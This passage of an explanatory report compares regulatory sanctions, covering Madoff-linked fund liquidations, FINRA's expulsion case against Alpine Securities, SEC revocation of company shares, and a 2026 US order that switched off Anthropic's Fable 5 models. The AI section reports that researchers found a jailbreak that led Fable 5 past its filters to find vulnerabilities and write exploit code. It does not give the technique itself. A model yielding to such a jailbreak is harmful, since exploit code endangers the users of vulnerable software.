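EU law has since become stricter on both points. A depositary that loses securities in its custody must normally return identical ones or their value, even if it delegated custody. It avoids liability only if an external event beyond its reasonable control caused the loss. Investors in retail funds may also hold the depositary liable directly, as long as this does not lead to double compensation or unequal treatment.

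Even under the older law, a depositary could face a large bill. Herald, another fund that invested with Madoff, sued HSBC's Luxembourg unit in 2009 to recover its assets. In October 2025 Luxembourg's highest court rejected the unit's appeal over the securities but accepted its appeal over a separate cash claim. HSBC set aside $1.1 billion, according to the Khaleej Times' *HSBC to take $1.1 billion hit after Luxembourg court ruling in Madoff case* (2025).

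### Who gets the money that remains

UBS had kept a small part of Luxalpha's money for daily cash needs and currency hedging. The liquidator asked for the assets UBS still held, but UBS objected that handing them over might conflict with the US trustee's work. A Luxembourg judge ordered UBS to transfer them to another bank within 24 hours or pay €1 million a day, according to Business Standard's *UBS must transfer Madoff-linked funds to liquidator*.

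Luxalpha's claim on Madoff's estate could be worth much more. By 31 March 2026, the trustee had recovered about $15.4 billion, and customers had received 72.8% of each claim he accepted, or all of it for smaller accounts (Picard (2026), in *Trustee's Thirty-Fifth Interim Report*). But he is contesting Luxalpha's claim, and he wants Luxalpha and a related fund to return money they withdrew before the collapse, about $796 million in the last 90 days and roughly $1.12 billion in the last six years. Much of that money probably went to investors who redeemed in time, so if the trustee wins, less would be left for those who stayed.

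In March 2026 the parties were still exchanging evidence. In June the trustee dropped his claims against the Access companies, including Luxalpha's last official manager, but his claims against the other defendants continue (United States Bankruptcy Court, Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order for Dismissal* (2026)).

The second fund, Luxembourg Investment Fund, shows what a settlement might look like. It agreed to pay $498.3 million, and the trustee accepted its claim of about $758.8 million. SIPC, the body that protects customers of failed US broker-dealers, announced the agreement in June 2025 (SIPC 2025), and a Luxembourg court approved it that November. At a payout of 72.8%, the claim is worth about $553 million, some $54 million more than the fund has to pay. Later distributions would increase that gain, which is modest after more than 16 years.

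### Revoking an adviser's registration in the US

In the US the SEC registers larger investment advisers, while the states register most smaller ones. Section 203(e) of the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 lets the SEC censure an adviser, limit its activities, suspend its registration for up to 12 months or revoke it. The SEC must first give notice and an opportunity for a hearing, and find that the sanction is in the public interest. The grounds include false statements in SEC filings, certain criminal convictions, wilful breaches of securities law and failure to supervise staff. The SEC can also sanction an adviser for misconduct by a person associated with the firm.

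Section 203(h) covers cancellation, which does not imply fault. The SEC must cancel a registration if it finds that the adviser no longer exists, is not doing business as an adviser or is no longer allowed to register with the SEC. EU law puts inactivity and misconduct in the same list, so it is easier to tell from the legal basis in the US whether a firm did anything wrong. Separate procedures apply to broker-dealers and to the registration of a company's shares.

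When the SEC revokes an adviser's registration, the adviser must stop giving advice for pay unless an exemption applies. Its clients still own their assets, which a bank or broker-dealer normally holds, and can hire another adviser. If the client is a mutual fund, its board has to find a new adviser, and the shareholders generally have to approve the contract.

Madoff's firm could avoid this separation because it was also a broker-dealer and could hold its clients' assets itself. It registered as an adviser only in 2006, after an SEC investigation. In January 2008 it reported 23 client accounts with $17.1 billion, but by that December it had more than 4,900 accounts with a supposed value of about $68 billion. Registration had given the SEC the power to revoke the firm's authorisation as an adviser, but not reliable information for deciding whether to do so.

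The SEC stopped Madoff's firm without a revocation hearing. It sued when agents arrested Madoff, and four days later a federal judge put a trustee in charge of the firm. In December 2009 the SEC tightened its custody rule. Advisers that hold client assets, either themselves or through an affiliate, now generally have to let an independent accountant make a surprise check of those assets once a year.

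## Alpine Securities and Gateway International: removing a broker or a company's shares from US markets

A broker-dealer normally needs both SEC registration and FINRA membership to trade securities for the public in the US, and it has to close if it loses either. Alpine Securities, a broker-dealer in Salt Lake City, has been fighting expulsion from FINRA since 2022. It has lost most of its arguments, but an appeals court agreed that FINRA, a private body, probably cannot shut a firm down before the SEC has reviewed the decision. The SEC can also stop trading in a company's shares while the company stays in business. It set out its test for doing so in a 2006 case against Gateway International Holdings, a small Californian company that had failed to file its financial reports.

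### Two permissions to trade

Section 15 of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires broker-dealers to register. Section 15(b) lets the SEC impose much the same sanctions on them as on investment advisers, from censure to revocation, on similar grounds and with the same right to a hearing. One ground is a court injunction against securities business.

The same section requires broker-dealers to join a registered securities association, with a narrow exception for firms that trade only on an exchange they belong to. FINRA is the only such association, as the law firm Sidley's *D.C. Circuit Enjoins FINRA from Expelling Member Before SEC Review* notes. A firm expelled from FINRA may still have its SEC registration, but it can no longer use it to deal with the public.

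López-Bermúdez's *Between Contract and Command* traces this arrangement to 1792, when 24 New York stockbrokers agreed to trade only with one another. Their exchange later fined or excluded members who broke its rules. Congress created the SEC after the crash of 1929, and in 1938 provided for a private association to police brokers who traded outside the exchanges. That association merged with the New York Stock Exchange's regulatory arm in 2007 to form FINRA. FINRA is a Delaware corporation that gets most of its money from members' fees, and its board has ten industry members, eleven public members and the chief executive. The SEC approves FINRA's rules and can change them.

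In an ordinary disciplinary case, FINRA's enforcement staff bring charges before a hearing panel. The firm can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, then to the SEC, which reviews the case afresh, and finally to a federal appeals court.

The threat of expulsion is also FINRA's main way of collecting fines, because a federal appeals court held in 2011 that it cannot sue members for unpaid fines.

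### Alpine's fees and FINRA's two cases

Alpine clears trades in the shares of very small companies, completing the trades and holding customers' cash and securities. It charged customers $5,000 a month to keep an account. When one customer's cash did not cover the fee, Alpine took money from the customer's money market fund. To cover the $3,396 still unpaid, it moved the customer's marketable securities into an account it used to liquidate debts. According to FINRA, most customers did not know about the fee, and some had to pay it to get their other holdings back.

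FINRA brought a complaint against Alpine Securities in 2019, and a hearing panel decided it on 22 March 2022. In FINRA's *Department of Enforcement v. Alpine Securities Corporation* (2022), the panel found that Alpine had misused and converted customers' money and securities, meaning it had treated them as its own. The panel also found that Alpine had traded without permission, charged unfair prices and withdrawn capital without authorisation. It expelled the firm, ordered it to pay about $2.3 million in restitution and ordered it to stop the misconduct permanently.

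Alpine appealed to the National Adjudicatory Council. The appeal automatically put the expulsion on hold, but the order to stop remained in force, as the law firm Stradley's *D.C. Circuit Ruling* explains. Alpine could have asked the SEC to review that order but chose not to. By April 2023, FINRA had concluded that the firm had broken the order more than 35,000 times and that it had charged over $4 million in unreasonable fees and commissions, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*.

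FINRA therefore started a second, expedited case to expel Alpine at once. It uses expedited cases for firms that ignore an order, fail to pay their dues or withhold information. A firm that loses one cannot appeal to the National Adjudicatory Council, though a committee of the council can choose to review the decision. At the time, an expulsion in an expedited case took effect before the SEC could review it.

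FINRA had disciplined Alpine more successfully over a simpler duty. According to an SEC opinion (2023), FINRA suspended the firm for failing to file an accurate audit report and withdrew the suspension when Alpine filed one. An expulsion would have been harder for Alpine to undo.

### Why the court made FINRA wait

Alpine had already sued FINRA in October 2022, arguing that the whole system was unconstitutional. It now asked for an injunction to stop the expedited case. The trial court refused, and Alpine appealed to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which ruled on 22 November 2024.

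The ruling rested on the private nondelegation doctrine. The government may let a private body help it regulate, but an accountable public agency must keep the final authority to approve, reject or change what that body does. Otherwise, a private organisation would exercise public power without answering to anyone voters can remove. The doctrine would also matter for a FINRA-style body for AI developers.

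Two of the three judges, Patricia Millett and Sri Srinivasan, applied the doctrine fairly simply. The law requires firms that trade securities to join FINRA, so expulsion shuts them out of the industry. In an expedited case, FINRA could expel a firm before any public official had examined whether the expulsion was justified. The SEC could suspend the expulsion during an appeal but did not have to, and deciding whether to suspend it would not settle whether it was justified.

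Alpine also had to show that it would suffer harm no later ruling could repair. The court accepted that an expelled firm would be out of business by the time the SEC got to its case, so the SEC's review "will almost always be too little too late". An individual whom FINRA bars from the industry can do other work during an appeal, but a firm set up to trade securities cannot. Trasta Komercbanka had no such protection when the ECB withdrew its licence.

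The court ordered FINRA not to expel Alpine until the SEC had fully reviewed the merits or the deadline for requesting that review had passed, but it did not stop the expedited hearing. Because the case was at a preliminary stage, the court decided only that Alpine was likely to win on this point. It said FINRA may enforce an expulsion once the SEC has upheld it.

### How much control the SEC needs

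Judge Justin Walker agreed with the limit on expulsion but wanted to stop the expedited case entirely. He disagreed with the majority mainly about when the government has to step in. *Piecing Alpine Together*, by the law firm Carlton Fields, explains that the majority thought a full SEC review at the end was usually enough. Walker replied that FINRA opens investigations, demands a firm's records and negotiates settlements long before the SEC sees a case. Many firms settle, and the SEC may never review those cases.

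Walker also argued that even if the courts treated FINRA as part of the government, it would have a problem under the Constitution's Appointments Clause, which says how the government must appoint officials with significant power. The Supreme Court held in 2018 that the clause covers the SEC's in-house judges, and Walker thought FINRA's hearing officers did nearly identical work. He thought Congress should not be able to avoid the clause by giving the same job to private employees.

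López-Bermúdez objects that private associations, such as those for estate agents and architects, also investigate and discipline their members. FINRA's members apply to join and agree to its rules, so its power over them comes partly from a contract. This is a reasonable defence of routine discipline but a much weaker one of expulsion, because a broker who rejects FINRA's terms usually has no lawful way to serve the public, whereas an architect can generally practise without joining the professional association. López-Bermúdez accepts much of this and thinks the SEC or a court should review severe penalties such as expulsion afresh.

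On 2 June 2025 the Supreme Court refused Alpine's request to hear the case. The Justice Department had opposed the request without defending FINRA's structure. It called the case "an especially poor vehicle for review", according to Carlton Fields' *U.S. Supreme Court Denies Alpine's Petition Challenging Constitutionality of FINRA Enforcement Proceedings*. The refusal is therefore weak evidence of what the justices think of FINRA. Later that month, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, the Court rejected a private nondelegation challenge to a telephone subsidy fund because the private company that ran it was subordinate to a federal agency. That reasoning helps FINRA somewhat, although the company had no power to put anyone out of business.

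Alpine's wider lawsuit returned to the trial court, where Judge Beryl Howell ruled for FINRA on seven of the eight counts on 23 April 2026 and held that she had no jurisdiction over the eighth. She found that FINRA is a private organisation and that the SEC has enough control over it. She wrote that one of Alpine's arguments "starts with wishful thinking", according to Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*. Alpine's lawyer said the firm would appeal.

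Dochtor Kennedy, a lawyer who represents brokers in other challenges to FINRA, told the magazine that SEC review is "symbolic at best". He said the SEC relies on a record that FINRA's own procedures produced, and that a regular court would give a firm more chances to present evidence. That criticism would apply even when the SEC reviews a case before the expulsion takes effect. The appeals court's ruling protects firms from having to close before that review, but it does less for a firm whose evidence isn't in the record.

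### What the delay costs customers

FINRA changed its rules on the day the Supreme Court turned down Alpine's petition. Its notice in the Federal Register (2025) goes further than the appeals court required. An expulsion after a full disciplinary case now also takes effect only after the firm has had a chance to seek SEC review. The same applies to expulsions for unpaid fines, cancellations of membership and refusals to let a disqualified firm stay. The firm generally has 30 days to apply for review, and if it does, it remains a member until the SEC has finished.

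Under the old rules, a firm that appealed a disciplinary decision to the SEC could automatically delay a fine or a suspension, but not an expulsion. The harshest sanction, which is also the hardest to reverse, therefore took effect first. That makes sense if FINRA expels only firms that are dangerous to their customers, but it leaves a wrongly expelled firm with no business to return to.

A firm benefits from the new rule's delay only if it responds to the charges and uses FINRA's own appeal. If a firm does not respond to a notice of cancellation, its membership ends within seven to 21 days. Cancellation is somewhat milder than expulsion because the firm can apply again as a new member.

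Alpine's case shows how long the delay can last. In FINRA's *Department of Enforcement vs. Alpine Securities Corporation* (2025), decided on 25 March 2025, the National Adjudicatory Council upheld the findings in part, expelled the firm again and cut the restitution to $802,678.77. FINRA's *Disciplinary Actions June 2025* (2025) lists the grounds for expulsion as the monthly fee, unauthorised transactions and the conversion of customers' assets. Alpine appealed to the SEC on 7 April. After several extensions, which FINRA did not oppose, Alpine's last brief was due on 13 January 2026, nearly four years after the hearing panel first expelled the firm.

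Alpine could stay in business during that time, so its customers were still exposed to a firm FINRA had twice found unfit. The order to stop charging unfair fees was supposed to protect them, but FINRA believed Alpine had violated it thousands of times. The expedited case has also been slow. In May 2025 a hearing officer put off ruling on Alpine's requests for a dismissal and a new trial, according to FINRA's *Order Deferring Ruling on Alpine Securities Corporation's Motion for Dismissal* (2025).

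The appeals court had good reason to worry that a firm could be closed by mistake. The better remedy for the delay is probably a faster SEC review, since the ruling sets no deadline for that review. The SEC could also ask a federal court for an emergency order to protect customers. A judge would then make the urgent decision, and FINRA would not have to act alone.

The council's decision would have expelled Alpine 90 days after the appeal deadline if the firm had not appealed. During those 90 days, Alpine could have done almost no securities business, according to the law firm Shumaker's *FINRA Issues Administrative Order and Decision Regarding Alpine Sanctions*. The delay probably exists to let customers move their accounts, which matters because a clearing firm holds their assets.

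A firm can also lose its business without being expelled. According to Shumaker's *FINRA Under Fire* (2026), the brokers Boustead Securities and Sutter Securities claim in a 2026 lawsuit that a public complaint by FINRA can immediately cut off a firm's access to the market. If they are right, delaying expulsion solves only part of the problem. Something similar happened to ABLV Bank when US banks stopped dealing with it over a proposed rule.

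Clearing agencies have a comparable power, because a broker needs someone to settle its trades. Law360's *SEC Scraps Broker's Fine But Backs Trade-Clearing Ban* reports that the SEC upheld the largest US clearing agency's decision to stop serving one brokerage but cancelled its fine against the firm. The brokerage had gone out of business by then.

### Does a firm have a right to a jury?

Judge Howell did not rule on the eighth count in Alpine's lawsuit, which was about jury trials and relied on *SEC v. Jarkesy*, a Supreme Court decision from June 2024. The SEC had accused George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, of misleading investors in two funds with $24 million in assets. One of the SEC's own judges heard the case, and the agency then fined Jarkesy and his firm $300,000, ordered the firm to give up profits and barred him from parts of the industry.

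The Court held six to three that the SEC must go to a federal court, where the defendant can have a jury, to fine someone for securities fraud. The Seventh Amendment protects the right to a jury in the kinds of cases that English common-law courts used to hear. Securities fraud closely resembles the old claim of fraud, and only those courts could impose a fine meant to punish or deter rather than just return what the victim lost.

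*Jarkesy* did not decide whether the SEC needs a jury to revoke a licence. A firm could argue that it does, because expulsion can punish and deter just as a fine does. Alpine has a better case than most, since the findings against it include conversion, which is also an old common-law claim. But the Court relied mainly on the money penalty, whereas revocation withdraws a permission that the government granted. US agencies have long revoked licences without juries, and the SEC can also say that it revokes a registration to protect investors, even if this harms the firm. The argument against requiring a jury seems more likely to win, at least where the firm's misconduct does not amount to fraud or theft.

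The SEC can work around *Jarkesy* by suing a broker-dealer in federal court, where a jury can decide the facts, and obtaining an injunction. The injunction is then a ground for revoking the firm's registration in a separate SEC hearing. *Jarkesy* may therefore slow some revocations without preventing them.

FINRA has no power to sue its members for penalties. It argues that the Seventh Amendment restrains the government, not a private association. In *OHO Order 26-13* (2026), a FINRA hearing officer refused a demand for a jury.

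Courts have mostly avoided deciding whether brokers are entitled to a jury. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2024) held that it lacked jurisdiction over a broker's demand for one. Judge Howell said in 2026 that Alpine would have to take its claim directly to an appeals court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026). She pointed out that the SEC or an appeals court could reverse the sanction if it agreed that Alpine should have had a jury.

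Eric Smith, the founder and main owner of a brokerage, argued that FINRA had no power over him because he had never registered with it. InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026) reports that the Sixth Circuit appeals court ruled against him but questioned how the SEC and FINRA can run such cases without juries. The court's remarks give other firms a reason to raise the point earlier in their own cases.

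### Taking a company's shares off the market

The SEC can also revoke the registration of a company's shares. A company whose shares trade publicly in the US normally has to register them and then publish quarterly reports and an annual report with audited accounts. Buyers need these reports to judge what the shares are worth. Section 12(j) of the Exchange Act lets the SEC suspend the registration for up to 12 months or revoke it if the company breaks the Act or the rules made under it. The SEC must first offer the company a hearing and find that suspension or revocation is necessary or appropriate to protect investors.

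Once an SEC order revokes the registration of a company's shares, section 12(j) forbids brokers to trade them. The order does not close the company or take away a licence to do its ordinary business, so a drug maker can keep selling drugs. Its shareholders can no longer sell through a broker, but they keep their shares, with any votes and dividends, and may find a private buyer. However, shares without a market or recent accounts are usually worth much less.

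Most cases concern missing reports. Gateway had failed to file a series of them, and the SEC used the case to explain how it decides whether to revoke. It weighs five factors:

| Factor | What the SEC considers |
|---|---|
| Seriousness | How much the breach harmed investors' ability to judge the company |
| Repetition | Whether the company missed one report or many |
| Culpability | Whether it knew about its duty and ignored it |
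| Remedy | What it has done to file the missing reports and prevent new breaches |
| Credibility | Whether the SEC can believe its promises to file on time |

The SEC revoked the registration of Gateway's shares. It accepted that this could harm the company's shareholders, who had done nothing wrong. But it did not treat that harm as decisive, because it also had to protect people who might later buy the shares without reliable information. It added that missing reports harm existing shareholders too.

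This reasoning is sound for future buyers but less convincing for existing owners, who lose the market for their shares and do not get the missing reports in return. A revoked company may even stop reporting. The managers who failed to file the reports may lose little if they own few shares, so the sanction falls mainly on people who had no control over the breach. TD Bank's shareholders also lost money because of other people's misconduct, but they could sell their shares at any time.

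In later cases the SEC made the test stricter. A company that has repeatedly failed to file can keep its registration only if the other factors are strongly in its favour. Impax Laboratories, a Californian maker of generic drugs, lost its registration in 2008 after more than three years without filing the required reports. The company kept operating and registered its shares again later that year, and they returned to Nasdaq in 2009.

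Impax shows that revocation under section 12(j) can be temporary in practice, though revocation of a bank's or broker's licence rarely is. To return to the market, the company has to file a new registration with audited accounts, which a healthy business can afford. Many of the companies that the SEC removes are dormant shells whose shareholders have little left to lose. Revoking a shell's registration prevents fraudsters from using it to promote worthless shares.

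In an emergency, the SEC can also act more quickly by halting trading in a share for up to ten business days without a hearing, for example if it suspects that someone is spreading false information. The effects can last much longer because brokers must generally check current information about the company before they quote prices again. Law360's *SEC's Peirce Says Trade Suspension Appeals Belong In Court* reports that the SEC refused to end a suspension it had imposed on a penny stock company during the COVID pandemic. Commissioner Hester Peirce agreed with the result but thought that such companies should be able to go straight to an appeals court.

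### How often the SEC and FINRA use these powers

The SEC's annual enforcement results list the cases it brings against companies that have not filed required reports. In most of these cases, the SEC seeks to revoke or suspend the registration of the company's shares.

| Year to September | Cases over missing reports | All SEC enforcement actions |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 129 | 760 |
| 2023 | 121 | 784 |
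| 2024 | 59 | 583 |

These are cases started, not an exact count of revocations, but they show that section 12(j) is used routinely. In 2025, by contrast, the ECB received only two proposals from national authorities to withdraw a bank's licence. Section 12(j) cases are more common because a missing report is simple to prove, many of the companies do not defend themselves, and nobody has to repay depositors or find a buyer for the business.

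FINRA expels far fewer firms, although it has more than 3,000 members. According to its own statistics, it expelled 24 firms in 2016, 20 in 2017, 16 in 2018 and six in 2019. Its list of disciplinary actions for June 2025 named one expelled firm, Alpine, whose expulsion was on hold.

On 17 June 2026 FINRA expelled Reid & Rudiger, a New York broker-dealer with nine brokers, for churning, which means trading excessively in customers' accounts to earn commissions. The firm agreed to the expulsion in a settlement, so FINRA did not have to wait for an appeal. The firm was already "dead in the water", according to *FINRA boots small New York B-D from industry over churning* (Kelly, 2026). A firm like this is easy to expel because it has little business left to defend. Expulsion still keeps it from starting again under the same registration, but comes too late to prevent its customers' losses.

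## Claude Fable 5: a model switched off by export controls in 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to switch off its two newest AI models three days after their release. US law does not require a licence to release a model, so there was none to revoke. The Commerce Department instead used export control law to create a licence requirement for these two models. Both were available again within three weeks, and Anthropic stayed in business.

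### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Only a small group of partners could use it, for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for the public and had filters that blocked such work. Anthropic had tested the filters with the US government before launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

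The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on a Friday, in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) quotes its main sentence, which required Anthropic, until further notice, to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" wherever located. This included foreigners living in the US and Anthropic's foreign staff. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations.

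The order took effect immediately. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

### Whether using a model is an export

Export controls limit what companies may send abroad or share with foreigners, mainly goods, software and technical knowledge with military uses. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the US can count as exporting it to that person's home country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter, which the government does not publish. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking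 equipment to China. It had never before used export controls to cut off access to an AI model.

Lutnick relied on two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the bureau require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, and Lutnick applied that rule to foreigners from every country.

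Many lawyers doubted that these powers went that far, because using a model over the internet may not be an export. A user sends a prompt and gets a reply, but never receives the model weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run the model. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau had treated remote access to cloud software as outside export controls. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that lawmakers thought the bureau lacked the power.

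The department could answer that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its replies, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. Engineers can similarly reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, but the rules do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the US as an export.

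Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic to the government. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, so a reply that helps someone build a cyber weapon might qualify as technology. But most replies give no such help, so to justify banning all foreign use on this basis, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters did not work.

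### The evidence behind the order

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The technique made Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that it made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the concern and that the government had provided only verbal evidence. It later reported that every other model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese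 model Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit code.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but it published results that outsiders could try to reproduce. The government published no technical evidence. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He said such assessments were the job of another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the case for an emergency shutdown looks weak, although strong safeguards can still have a dangerous gap.

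Some observers suspected a political motive. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Trasta Komercbanka alleged political motives when it lost its licence, but in that case judges examined the allegation and found no evidence for it.

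### What customers lost

Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, but there is no public estimate of their total losses. The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5* reported that subscribers could use the model at no extra cost until 22 June, so the shutdown took away ten days of a 14-day introductory offer. When the model returned, Anthropic included it in subscriptions for another week, for up to half of each customer's weekly usage limit. Tech Jack Solutions (2026), citing Forbes, reported that the company also offered partial refunds to people who had upgraded between 9 and 14 June.

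Most customers could switch to an older Claude model or a competitor's. This was harder for Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose that makes AI tools for lawyers and has employees in Canada. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that the company called Fable 5 integral to building and running its platform and claimed a contractual right to use it. Legion sued the government on 23 June to overturn the order. According to TechSpot, it said that every day without the model eroded its ability to survive. That claim is surprising for a product that had been on sale for three days, and Legion had a reason to stress the harm.

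The organisations using Mythos 5 for cyber defence may have had a stronger complaint, because they lost a tool with few substitutes. Broadband Breakfast's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026) reports that more than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders asked the government to lift the order, arguing that it could help US adversaries more than hurt them.

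The shutdown hurt Fable 5's customers much less than a bank's closure hurts the bank's customers. They had no savings at stake, whereas some of ABLV Bank's creditors are still waiting for their money after eight years. The harm was also limited because the model was very new. If companies had built their products around it for a year, an overnight shutdown would have cost them far more.

### How Anthropic got its models back

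Anthropic's technical staff met with officials almost every day. On 26 June Lutnick allowed trusted US organisations on a list, and their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5 again. He also exempted Anthropic's foreign staff. He reserved the right to "reevaluate and adjust" the requirements, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

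Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again worldwide the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, contribute to standards for later models and tell the government about malicious activity, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. The company also promised to give officials early access to its most capable future models, along with staff and computing power for testing.

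The company had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, which remains a minor inconvenience for customers.

TD Bank is also working through a list of corrections, but it has stayed open. Supervisors could hardly have closed it for 18 days and then reopened it, because its depositors would have left. A model works as well after a shutdown as before, so a temporary halt is a more practical sanction for AI than for banking.

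### The executive order and OpenAI's limited release

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on voluntary government access to models before their release. Trump had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). That draft would have given the government up to 90 days of access, while some in the industry wanted 14. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) explains that the signed order allows up to 30.

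Under the text the White House published, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models have advanced enough cyber capabilities to be "covered frontier models". Officials also help developers choose the trusted partners that get such a model early. The 30 days of government access come before the release to partners, so the public could wait longer than some press reports suggested when they described the 30 days as a period before public release.

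Agencies had until 1 August to design this framework, so it did not yet exist when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. The order did not prevent him from acting. Its statement that it authorises no mandatory licensing covers only the section on the framework, and another section preserves agencies' existing powers.

In late June two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI agreed. On 26 June it opened a preview to about 20 partners whom the government had approved individually, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* called the limited preview a short-term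 step and said such a process should not become "the long-term default".

CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July. *Scoop* (2026), from Axios, cites a source who said the administration had given OpenAI permission. A White House official denied this, saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

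The official was right about the law, since nobody had ordered OpenAI to do anything. But OpenAI received the request less than two weeks after the government had forced Anthropic to switch off two models. Kessler later told Congress, S&P Global reported, that his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict models whose developers ignore the path set out in the executive order, and that companies now know this. The threat of a severe sanction likewise encourages voluntary compliance in Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid. Kahn (2026), in *Decision on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*, concluded that the US has a licensing regime for frontier AI and does not want to admit it. This fairly describes the pressure on OpenAI, although a bank, unlike OpenAI, can read the conditions for its licence.

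### Halting a model and ending a developer's business

The five questions from the bank cases show how little procedure there was.

| Question | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | A bank for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided? | The Commerce Secretary | The ECB, after a proposal from Estonia's supervisor (Versobank) |
| On what grounds? | A risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, without details | Breaches on a closed legal list (Versobank) |
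| What stopped? | Access to two models | All banking business (Versobank) |
| What happened to customers? | They used other models for 18 days | Small depositors got their money first, while larger creditors waited for years (ABLV) |
| Was there a hearing or appeal? | No formal hearing before the order took effect | Written comments before the decision, then review and two levels of court (Versobank) |

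Lutnick did not need anyone else's agreement. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but Kessler said that "is informed" letters do not require their formal approval. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) asked whether Commerce had skipped the consultation and public notice that the 2018 act requires for controls on emerging technology. They also asked whether Anthropic had received the evidence and a chance to fix the problem. If Sacks is right, the company had at least an informal chance to fix it.

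Anthropic could in theory have applied for the "individually-validated license" that Lutnick now required, but that kind of licence suits a shipment of chips better than a service with millions of users. The company negotiated instead, and the government lifted the order a week after Legion sued to overturn it.

The order was closer to a suspension than to a revocation like Versobank's, which ended its banking business. Anthropic could still train models, sell its older ones and sign new customers. Its annualised revenue had passed $47 billion in May, before Fable 5 was released. On 1 September it released an improved version, Fable 5.1, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

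Ending Anthropic's right to operate as a frontier developer would have meant stopping it from training or offering any frontier model. Lutnick's letter did not do this, but the department could come close by imposing the same requirement on each new model, which would leave the company with only ageing products to sell. The ban on foreign staff could also have slowed Anthropic's research, and Rozenshtein points out that it might have shut out some of the people needed to fix the safeguards.

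### Fast, but without set rules

The episode shows that a government can, in a single evening, stop a closed model, meaning one that runs only on servers its developer controls or rents. Officials needed only one company to obey, and Anthropic complied despite disagreeing with the order. They did not have to find a buyer, repay depositors or appoint a liquidator, as they might when closing a bank. The order would not have stopped the model if Anthropic had published the weights, because other people would have had copies.

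It is much less clear that the shutdown made anyone safer. The government wanted to keep the models from foreign military intelligence, but it also cut off American hospitals, businesses and cyber defenders that might have used them. If Anthropic's tests are right, anyone who wanted the exploit code could have got it from another model that evening.

Five members of the U.S. Senate (2026) argued in August that the damage extends beyond the 18-day shutdown. Customers who fear another sudden shutdown may avoid relying on American models, and some may choose Chinese ones. The senators noted that a Chinese AI company's share price had roughly doubled after the order. This is weak evidence, since the price could have risen for other reasons. Such a short interruption also probably changed few long-term contracts.

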